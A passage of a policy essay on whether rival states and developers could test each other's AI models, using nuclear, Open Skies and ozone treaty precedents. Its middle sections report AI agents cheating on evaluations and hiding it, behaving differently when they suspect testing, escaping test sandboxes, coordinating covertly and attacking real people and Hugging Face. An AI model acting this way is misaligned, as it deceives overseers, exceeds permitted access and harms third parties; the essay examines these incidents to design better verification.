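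Full membership lasts only if the gain from examining each rival is at least 7 ÷ 9, or about 0.78. If that gain fell from 1 to 0.7, perhaps because members had begun to withhold their best models, each member would get 26.3 by staying and 27 by leaving. One would leave, and the rest would have fewer models to examine, so others would follow until only three remained. A regime like this could therefore appear stable for years and then collapse after a small change.

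The small number of frontier developers makes a cross-testing agreement harder to sustain. Having few parties helps an agreement that relies on the threat to stop, but cross-testing is worth more to each party when it has more rivals to examine. With only six parties and the other figures unchanged, each would have to gain 1.4 per rival, instead of 0.78, for all six to stay.

The numbers are also based on every model being equally worth examining. Suppose one of the ten parties leads the others, and examining its model is worth 3, while examining any other model is worth 0.75. Each follower gets 29 inside the full group and wants to stay. The leader can examine only the followers' models, so it gets 26.75 inside and would get 27 outside if the other nine carried on. But without the leader's model, each of the nine would get 23 inside and could get 24 by leaving, so they too would start to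 leave.

A leader that foresaw this would stay. The followers could also persuade it to stay with small payments, and in this example nine payments of 0.05 each would be enough. In practice they might offer the leader deeper access than it gave them, or pay more of the cost of testing. The leader would have to believe that its departure would break up the group, and the followers would have to agree on who paid.

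Even in the favourable version, the wish to examine rivals can't bring the ten parties together in the first place. If three have joined, five more must join at about the same time to reach the tipping point. Each of the five would go from 9 to 21 if they all joined, but a party that joined alone would drop from 9 to 5. A minimum-participation clause set at nine could solve this, because each of the nine would then prefer to stay. A gain of more than about 2.3 per rival would also solve it, because a fourth party would then want to join the first three, as would each party after it.

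Nobody has measured how much developers gain from examining rivals' models, but the evidence suggests that they gain little. Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic valued came from having their own models tested, which outsiders can also do. Their draft contract left out unreleased models, where members would benefit most. Chinese developers release for free much of what American testers want to see. The leading companies would learn the least from examining rivals' models and risk the most by opening their own.

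By itself, the wish to examine rivals' models could probably support occasional exchanges between developers of similar strength, especially about dangers that threaten them both. It could also help keep a broad regime together once most of the important developers had joined, provided they submitted their best models. But it is too weak to persuade a leading developer to open its unreleased models to a competitor, or to persuade a state to join if it can download the models it wants to examine.

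## What happened when rival states inspected each other

OpenAI and Anthropic have published only one exchange of tests, so there is little evidence from AI on whether rivals keep examining each other. States have been inspecting each other's weapons for much longer. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, call the American and Soviet work on verifying arms control instructive for talks with China about AI, "while not completely analogous". Some agreements in that history lasted for decades, but rarely because states wanted to inspect their rivals.

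### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. From 31 March 1976, it barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The two countries did not ratify the treaty until 1990, though both said they were obeying it.

Each side watched the other's tests from abroad with seismometers, which easily detect an explosion of that size. The hard part was working out the yield from the strength of the shaking. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general formula:

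magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + a correction for the test site

The Americans had worked out A and B from explosions of known size, many of them in Nevada. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, but the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not, so the same bomb looked bigger there. American scientists had known about the problem since the 1960s, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska. In 1977 a US Air Force review panel agreed to correct for the difference, but to avoid missing a violation it chose a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. Some Soviet tests therefore still looked too big, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

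US officials also put the uncertainty in their estimates at a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test therefore had only one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less. Pentagon witnesses made cheating sound easier than that when they told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 might have been as large as 300. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, puts the chance of getting away with two such tests at one in 1,600. Even a crude measurement can deter repeated cheating if its errors are random, because the cheat can't know in advance whether a measurement will be too high or too low. This is less reassuring for AI, because a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them produces the same error every time.

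The two governments could have settled the argument easily by exchanging test data. The treaty required each to hand over data on two past tests from each distinct testing area, which the other could have used to correct its measurements. But that exchange had to wait for ratification, and some American senators opposed ratification because they didn't trust the measurements.

Ronald Reagan's administration asked for a different method, called CORRTEX. Workers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and inspectors calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The Soviet Union wanted to ban all nuclear tests and preferred seismometers, which can also detect secret explosions. CORRTEX can't do that, because inspectors need advance notice and a hole near the bomb.

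Van der Vink and Paine argue that this weakness was part of CORRTEX's appeal to American officials who wanted to keep testing, because the time the two sides spent on a method that was useless for policing a total ban delayed the ban. The two writers weren't neutral. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group that had set up its own seismometers around the Soviet site. But a senior Pentagon official described the same strategy in print soon after leaving the government in 1988. A demand to inspect a rival can therefore be sincere or a way of avoiding limits on oneself. A government could use the same tactic in AI by insisting on access that it knew the other side would refuse.

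Both countries also had secrets to protect. A cable near a nuclear explosion picks up the electromagnetic pulse, and Lamb explains that analyzing the pulse in detail would reveal sensitive information about the bomb's design. Engineers therefore built the CORRTEX equipment not to record such information, and the United States could insist that Soviet equipment work the same way.

In December 1987, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to try out both methods in a Joint Verification Experiment, with one explosion at each country's test site. The Soviets had suggested that each side bring its own bomb to the other's site, so that the visitors would know roughly what yield to expect. Instead, each host exploded its own bomb, and both sides agreed to treat the reading from a cable in the bomb's own hole as the true yield. The agreement on how to run the two tests was 105 pages long. The Americans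 flew a drilling rig and crew to Kazakhstan because the Soviets couldn't drill the two deep holes accurately enough.

The Nevada test took place on 17 August 1988, with an expected yield of about 140 kilotons. The two cables used for CORRTEX, the method the United States had promoted, gave readings of about 155 and 163, which would put the test over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismometers gave 140. Lamb calculated that two CORRTEX readings that high had only about one chance in 300 if the yield really was 140 and the method was as accurate in Nevada as the State Department claimed. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty, and the chief American negotiator said the Soviets had no problem with it.

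The Soviet test followed on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom estimated its yield from seismic data at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site readings (*Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988*). Their result supported earlier findings that the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) calls the data from the experiment key to bringing the treaty into force. The two governments added a protocol that gave each side the right to measure, on site, any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). The US Senate consented unanimously in September 1990, and the treaty took effect on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test on 24 October, so the Americans never used their new right to measure a Soviet test.

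The limit had therefore held for 14 years without routine on-site inspection, through roughly 220 American and 278 Soviet explosions. One reason is that obeying it required little sacrifice. Both countries had almost two years between signing and the start date to test larger warheads, and the United States used that time to get the data it needed for its next generation of weapons. The inspections made ratification politically possible, but neither country had needed them to stay within the limit. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the experiment's main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists.

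The two sides tried rival methods on the same explosion, agreed beforehand whose reading would count, and used equipment that recorded only what the treaty required. AI testers could copy this approach. Three national institutes have already compared methods on a single model in the International Network's 2024 pilot.

But a bomb's yield is a single number that is very little help in building the bomb, whereas a thorough test of a model's hacking ability can produce working attacks. AI developers can also avoid testing far more easily. Seismometers abroad will detect a large nuclear explosion whether or not the host country cooperates, while a company can use an untested model internally without anyone outside noticing. And the experiment took nine months from the leaders' agreement to the second explosion. In that time, an AI developer may replace the model that the testers wanted to examine.

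### Photographing each other from the air

The Treaty on Open Skies comes closer to cross-testing, because it gave members a regular look at each other. It was signed in 1992, came into force in 2002, and eventually had 34 members in Europe, North America and northern Asia. Each could fly unarmed aircraft over the others and photograph any part of their territory. The host could change a route for weather or safety but couldn't declare a military base off limits.

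Members divided up the flights each year. According to Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, the United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus together, while every other member had 12 or fewer. Portugal had to accept only two, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. A country without a suitable aircraft could join another member's flight, and any member could request copies of the pictures from any flight. The treaty also fixed the cameras' resolution so that flights couldn't reveal more than members had agreed to show.

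This arrangement most benefited countries that could observe little on their own. Satellite pictures are often as good as those from the flights, or better, but most members had little or no access to them. The United States and Russia had their own satellites and still gained something from the flights, because satellites follow fixed orbits and can't photograph the ground through cloud. But they had much less to lose by leaving than a small state that relied on the flights.

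Members of the Open Skies Treaty argued over its rules for years. From 2010 Russia closed a strip along its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia to observation flights, and from 2014 it limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. The United States restricted Russian flights over Hawaii in 2017. In 2018 the dispute between Russia and Georgia stopped members from agreeing on quotas, so no regular flights took place that year. Even so, members made over 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2020.

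The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, citing Russian violations. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, also alleged that Russia appeared to be using pictures from the treaty's flights to target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision weapons (The Moscow Times, 2021). Whether or not he was right, photographs taken to reassure governments can also help them plan attacks. Similarly, a report on how to get past an AI model's safeguards could help someone misuse the model.

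America's allies wanted to keep the treaty. Ten NATO members and two partner countries said they regretted the decision. They shared the concerns about Russia, but no other member suggested that Russia's breaches were serious enough to endanger the treaty. Davis adds that the Trump administration had already left two other arms control agreements, the Iran nuclear deal and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The exit may therefore reflect that administration's view of such agreements as much as the value of the flights.

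After the American exit, Russian aircraft could still photograph American forces in Europe, while American aircraft could no longer fly over Russia. But Moscow expected America's allies to pass their pictures on to Washington. In December 2020, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Russia demanded legally binding promises that members would not share their pictures with the United States and would let Russia fly over American bases on their territory. Sixteen European countries rejected the ultimatum. Joe Biden's government then decided not to rejoin, and Russia left in December 2021.

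Thus, the smaller states stayed in the treaty to observe their rivals, but the two powers that most needed reassurance about each other left. The other 32 members promised to continue, although almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members don't fly over one another. The Carnegie Endowment's *Is There a Future for Open Skies Without Russia?* (2021) had predicted that the treaty would be only symbolic without Russia. Unlike the cross-testing group in the ten-party example, this group didn't shrink further when its most valuable members left, probably because membership required so little of those who stayed. A testing regime that delayed its members' releases would be less likely to keep its remaining members after such a loss.

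American testers can already download China's open-weight models, so they are in much the same position as a country with good satellites. China could fear that a British institute would share its findings on a Chinese model with Washington, and it might demand a promise like the one Russia failed to get. AI testing is also harder to arrange by treaty than Open Skies was, because a state controls its own airspace but most frontier models belong to companies. American companies submit theirs for US testing only voluntarily.

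The Open Skies Treaty's fixed limit on camera resolution is a more encouraging precedent. Countries could similarly agree in advance which tools AI testers may use and what they may record, though they would have to update the list much more often. Open Skies took ten years to enter into force after it was signed.

### Nuclear inspection with four states outside

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has lasted for over half a century even though some states refused to join. The Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* describes it as a two-tier bargain. Five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) promised to work towards disarmament and to help other members get peaceful nuclear technology. In exchange, the others agreed never to seek nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, an arrangement Argentina called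 "the disarmament of the disarmed".

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons, although Israel doesn't admit it. North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty survived all the same. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, North Korea is the only country to have withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

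That record is impressive, but it is hard to know how much of it the treaty caused. Many members may never have wanted a bomb, and countries that did want one had good reason not to sign. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 quantitative studies and finds that their results vary. There were also near misses, including Iraq, which built up an advanced weapons programme while it was a member. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Their routine visits had covered the nuclear sites and material that Iraq declared, just as pre-release testing covers only the models that a developer submits.

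Information about other countries is one reason to stay in the treaty. Supporters argue that the treaty leaves each member less uncertain about what the others are doing and makes cheating less attractive. This is the nuclear record's best support for the self-interest argument, but nuclear inspection isn't much like cross-testing. An international agency carries out the inspections, and a member learns that its neighbour's uranium is accounted for without seeing inside the neighbour's laboratories. Reassurance was also never the only benefit, since members receive technology and a promise of disarmament.

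The treaty also doesn't require the five nuclear powers to open their weapons programmes to the agency, so the biggest rivals never had to expose their most valuable secrets. An AI treaty with the same structure would exempt the United States and China from testing. It might stop other countries from building dangerous models, but it would do nothing about the race between the two leaders.

The harm that refusers can do also differs between nuclear weapons and AI. A country's security depends heavily on whether its neighbours and enemies have nuclear weapons, so a group of neighbours can gain from giving them up even if Pakistan keeps its own. An AI agent that escapes in one country can attack computers in any other, so members of a testing regime would get less protection from one another's restraint than members of the nuclear treaty do.

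The comparison between nuclear and AI inspections is weakest on what inspectors can count. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium and check the totals against a country's records. If someone moves a kilogram to a secret site, the declared site is a kilogram short. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inspector could confirm that every declared model was present without learning whether copies existed elsewhere.

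For this reason, some proposals count chips instead, including *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). (OpenAI and others have suggested an AI body modelled on the nuclear agency.) Advanced AI chips are physical objects, and a frontier developer needs huge numbers of them in large, visible buildings. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under comparable export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. In his plan, only countries with certified AI rules could import the best chips, which would give countries a reason to join besides seeing rivals' models.

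His plan depends on computing power continuing to drive most of the progress in AI. He acknowledges that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for chips, or if developers learned to spread training across many scattered sites. Counting chips could show inspectors where someone might be training a large model, but it would help much less in finding a stolen or published one, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it.

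## What a test by a rival or a foreign body can show

A nuclear inspector who weighs a kilogram of uranium knows what the reading means. A test score for an AI model is harder to interpret. Before a government or a rival relies on one, the tester has to establish four things:

- The model in the test is the one that people use.
- The test drew out its full ability.
- The model behaves outside the test as it did inside it.
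- The developer isn't withholding something more capable.

### The right model at full strength

Versions of a model that share a name can differ in what they can do. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026, and a month later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed a simulated break-in in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A certificate based on the April version would not have reflected this ability.

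The tested version of a model can also be more capable than the released one. Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the nonprofit METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic also sells the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with stricter safeguards. A test without safeguards shows what the underlying model can do, but not what a Fable customer could get it to do.

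A tester can identify a model exactly by computing a hash, a short code that changes if any bit of the model file changes. But somebody has to compute it on the developer's machines, and two copies with the same hash can still run with different instructions, tools and filters.

Drawing out a model's full ability takes time and computing power. In its May tests, AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The limit made results comparable but understated what the models could do. In December, the institute reported results from its newest test, Zero Energy, which imitates a well-defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in every time it finished a run, and its median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the May limit. Under the May limit, the institute would very likely have recorded a failure.

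Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons the results could overstate or understate what the models can do. A mistake in the network gave the models an easier start than the institute had intended, and no human defenders were watching. But the models might have done better with a larger budget, better tools or a person guiding them. AISI described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. If a treaty limit depended on Zero Energy, a developer could reasonably argue that the score was too high, and its critics that it was too low.

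Cheating also distorts scores. The institute ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online. When testers asked about the cheating, the models admitted it less than half the time (Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026)). A tester who sees only the final score could mistake cheating for skill.

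### Does good behaviour in a test carry over?

It is harder still to predict how a model will behave when it doesn't think it is being tested. In December 2026 AISI reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation.

Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models, but it is narrower because it counts only the test conversations in which signs inside the model linked its awareness of a test to something it did. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

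A test could greatly understate misconduct if the model behaves better when it considers that it might be in a test. Suppose a tester watches a model for 300 runs and sees no misconduct. If the true rate in the test were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so the tester can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly in the 96% of runs where it considers that it might be in a test, and never considers this in real use. Only 4% of the runs then show its normal behaviour, so the rate of misconduct in real use could be as high as 25%. The real effect may be far smaller, because a model that considers the possibility of a test doesn't necessarily believe it or act on it.

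A model may also behave worse because it thinks the situation isn't real. After Mythos 5 attacked real people during a British test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

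Newer Claude models do better in such recreations. In one, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the company and the British institute disagree on whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models recognizing that they are being tested, even though the two were on good terms and had studied the same incident. Two rival governments would find it much harder to agree on how to interpret such a result, especially if one wanted to block the model.

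Evaluators acknowledge these limits. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. A post from Redwood Research argues that current assessments of models' behaviour are less reliable than developers' reports suggest. Anthropic says its own pre-release checks gave no warning of how badly Mythos 5 could behave. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

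The tests still have value. Mallen sees fairly strong evidence that today's models don't cheat in pursuit of any goal beyond their current task, which he calls "really good news". A bad result is more informative than a good one, because it proves that the model can behave badly in at least some circumstances. But *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, recommends relying less on tests before release and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated approval. This would suit a national regulator better than a foreign tester, which usually loses its special access once the model is on sale.

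### The model nobody submitted

Even a perfect test of one model can't show that the developer has nothing better. When METR tested the early version of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic already had a newer model for internal use. METR knew about it, and could estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research inside the company only because Anthropic cooperated. It estimated a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

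Four American developers have given an outside tester more access than most regimes would ask for. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided METR with their most capable internal models and a lot of unpublished information for a May 2026 report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The report shows that companies will sometimes open their best models to outsiders, but the outsiders still depend largely on a company's word about which model is its best. To check this, they would need the company's training records, access to its staff and some account of how it uses its chips.

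### What testers can't afford

Some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often share a single connection to it, with a usage cap that prevents large tests. The head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that 10 to 14 days' notice before a release is common.

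The median Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. At that price, giving five models 475 runs each, as many as in the cheating study, would cost about $400,000, so one experiment would use 4% of the US centre's annual budget. Building the test can cost more than running it. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time the institute used it. An evaluation company told Axios that to build a harder hacking test responsibly, it would have to buy secret software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments.

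Testers also depend on the companies' own AI to analyse the results. METR's chief scientist said the models it used to analyse OpenAI's rogue agents were similar to those agents and often accepted their reasoning (The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). An international regime could fix some of these problems with money, guaranteed access and a minimum testing period. These measures would help least with models recognising that they are being tested, a problem even the best-funded developers haven't solved.

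### When the test does the damage

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their safeguards reduced. The test machines had no direct internet connection, only a link to an internal store of software packages (OpenAI, 2026). The agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the store's software.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on a board they had set up themselves, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The design of the test contributed to this behavior. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident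 and the road ahead*, 2026). OpenAI also missed a chance to intervene. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

Anthropic found its three similar incidents by searching about 141,000 records of its own tests. In August it found a fourth, which had happened in January. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

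The British case is the most relevant to an international regime because a state body, AISI, was testing another country's models. Over four days in late July, AISI ran seven models in 122 attempts to break into simulated networks. It deliberately gave the models internet access because a real attacker would have it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it used fake identities to press a software developer to accept malicious code. The developer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

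Britain and Anthropic handled this calmly. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of an alert, and both sides later published investigations. Adversaries would find such an incident much harder to handle. If Chinese testers were running an American model and it broke into an American power company, Washington would have to decide quickly whether the break-in was an accident or an attack with a safety test as the excuse. The channel for reporting AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on could help, but only if the testers noticed the escape first and China was willing to report it.

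Countries that test each other's models would therefore need to agree beforehand on how to isolate the test machines, who watches the test live, who can stop it and who pays for any damage. Adding safeguards can delay testing. AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests in August and resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after it had restricted internet access and added live monitoring (UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). Two months is a long delay when developers release new models every few weeks. An isolated test is also less like a real attack, so it may reveal less of what a model can do. Safeguards can also fail. OpenAI had meant to isolate its test, but that didn't prevent the escape. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside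 a test environment.

This gives developers good reason to be careful about whom they trust with an unprotected model. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they can run its unreleased models without safeguards against use in hacking. Similar requirements between countries would be sensible, but a government that wanted to refuse a foreign tester could set them too high for any foreign laboratory to meet.

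### A competitor's verdict

Rival developers have the engineers and computing power that independent testers lack, and they want to find faults. But they may also exaggerate faults to delay a competitor, or keep a weakness secret to use later. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some people doubt American and Chinese labs would ever review each other's models, because the competition is so fierce. Nobody seems to have measured how far rivalry distorts test results. OpenAI and Anthropic were fair to each other when they tested each other's models in 2025, but no launch depended on the results.

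An invented example illustrates the effects of bias. Suppose one model in five has a serious fault. A neutral tester finds 80% of the faults and wrongly flags 10% of the sound models. A rival is more skilled and finds 90% of the faults, but it also wrongly flags half of the sound models.

| Tester | Chance of a real fault after an alarm | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 67% | 5% |
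| Rival that exaggerates | 31% | 5% |
| Rival that exaggerates and hides half the faults it finds | 18% | 22% |

The exaggerating rival's alarms are much less reliable than the neutral tester's, but its clean reports are just as reliable, because a competitor has no reason to praise a model that it could honestly criticise. If the rival also hides half of what it finds, its reports are almost useless, because neither an alarm nor a clean report moves the chance of a fault more than two points from the 20% estimated without any test.

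Exaggeration is the easier problem to solve, because the regime could ignore a rival's warning until the rival hands over its evidence and a neutral tester repeats the result. This works well for claims about hacking, where a break-in either succeeds or fails, but less well for claims about how a model tends to behave, since the dispute may be over what the behaviour means.

Secrecy is harder to catch, because nobody can check a report that was never written. A second tester would help. In the example, the secretive rival leaves 55% of faults unreported. If an honest tester with the same skill also examined the model independently, the share that neither reported would fall to 5.5%.

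States have a stronger motive than companies to keep a weakness secret, since their intelligence services can use it for years. The National Security Agency, which has a role in the American testing scheme, also spies on foreign communications. A Chinese developer would have reason to wonder whether American testers reported everything they found, and an American developer would have the same doubt about Chinese testers.

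### Testers with no model to sell

METR is the best example of a neutral tester. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR staff and a Redwood Research scientist work on its premises for six days. They received over a thousand complete records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had first said that the agents were looking for the test's answers. The outside researchers added to that account by concluding that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

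But OpenAI set the terms. The investigators mostly examined a single week, though the agents' misconduct had begun in May, and the company could remove unpublished information from their report. METR took no payment, but in a report quoted by NPR, it acknowledged that its access to unreleased models and to partly free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Critics point out that one of the lead investigators is married to a researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Anthropic has agreed to better terms, giving METR eight weeks to investigate the company's four incidents, with a possible extension, and allowing employees to share confidential information.

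A tester can be independent of companies without being neutral between countries. METR is American, and so were all four developers in its May report. Beijing would have little reason to trust METR's findings about an American model or to let it examine a secret Chinese one. Both countries might accept a joint body with American and Chinese staff, but that body would have to build the skills and trust that METR already has, starting from nothing.

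Evaluators who work inside a company can learn which models exist, watch training and check that the launch version is the one that passed the tests. They are therefore the best answer to the problem of withheld models. Amodei wants a law to require them, and OpenAI has announced that it will allow some form of them too, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197*. But the arrangement is only a few months old, and Anthropic's first partner, Accenture, isn't fully independent of the company. Such access would also be very hard to extend to foreigners. In June the US government banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, so it is very unlikely to let a Chinese inspector work there.

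### Checking a model without copying it

A secure facility could let two countries check each other's models without letting either take a copy. Engineers have drafted a design in which the owner of a data centre and the visiting country each use their own computers. The computers exchange only light signals through glass fibre, so neither side has to connect its electronics to the other's.

The check would work in four steps:

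1. The visitor's machine computes a hash of every answer that leaves the building. The owner can see the hashes and confirm that they contain no secrets.
2. The visitor picks some of the answers at random.
3. The owner sends the model and the original requests to a sealed room, where both countries' machines run them again and compare the hashes.
4. Only a signed verdict leaves the room, stating whether the answers matched and kept to the agreed rules.

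The arithmetic is the same as for the 300 clean test runs. If 300 random checks find nothing wrong, the visitor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the answers broke the rules. With 10,000 clean checks, the figure falls to 0.03%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre.

This would confirm which model people were using. It would also make test awareness less of a problem, because the inspectors would examine answers to real requests. But it is poor at finding rare events. If one answer in a million helps somebody build a weapon, 300 checks have only a 0.03% chance of catching one. The sealed room would also need far more equipment before testers could spend days there drawing out a model's hacking ability.

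The design is the least mature of these options, an early proposal that still needs a lot of engineering. It suits finished models better than training, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. Each country would have to bring its own computer, because there is no accepted way to prove that a computer has no hidden functions. The check covers only the buildings that the owner has declared, so a developer could pass it while running a better model somewhere else.

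## Making refusal costly

Outside testers learn nothing about a model that its developer withholds, and the leading developers probably do not want to examine rivals' models enough to submit their own. The main alternative is for members of a testing regime to deny refusers something they need, such as customers, chips or computing services, until they agree to take part.

### The ozone treaty and climate clubs

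The best-known precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so each country had a reason to let the others pay for the change. CFCs also looked hard to give up, since goods and services involving them were worth $28 billion a year in the United States in 1987, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

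UNEP's *Article 4*, the treaty text that the UN Environment Programme publishes, sets out how members must treat countries that stay outside:

- Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. The amended text from UNEP sets the date at 1 January 1990.
- They had to list products that contain the chemicals, and then stop importing those from non-members too.
- They had to study whether to ban goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics that a factory had cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided that this wasn't feasible.
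- They couldn't offer new subsidies or aid for exporting equipment that would help non-members make the chemicals.

The treaty also put pressure on exporters. It defined a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, countries could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so a country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-member was counted as consuming 100 tonnes instead of 80. The OECD explains that this gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join.

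A country could escape the import bans without joining the treaty if it obeyed the treaty's limits, reported its data and convinced a meeting of the members that it was in full compliance. The bans therefore penalized countries for continuing to pollute rather than for staying out of the treaty.

By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the treaty, and every United Nations member has since done so. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) describes such trade limits as a way to bring outsiders in and stop them from benefiting from other countries' efforts. Scott Barrett, whose theory of treaties underlies the ten-party model, thinks the limits worked well enough to copy. In January 2024, he and several co-authors called for more narrow, binding agreements on the Montreal model, according to his Project Syndicate columnist page, *Scott Barrett*.

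It is hard to say how much of the treaty's success came from the trade limits. Developing countries also got financial help and ten extra years to comply. DuPont, the main American producer, had said in 1986 that substitutes could be on sale within five years. The OECD warns against considering the trade limits separately from the rest of the treaty. The limits may have worked partly because joining was already becoming cheaper.

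The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable penalty. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require deep cuts, and that Kyoto did none of these. After the United States refused to ratify it, Canada and Japan demanded easier terms in return for staying, and got them. A large country that refuses to join can thus weaken a treaty by giving members an excuse to ask for easier terms. If the United States or China stayed out of an AI testing regime, other countries' developers would probably demand shorter tests.

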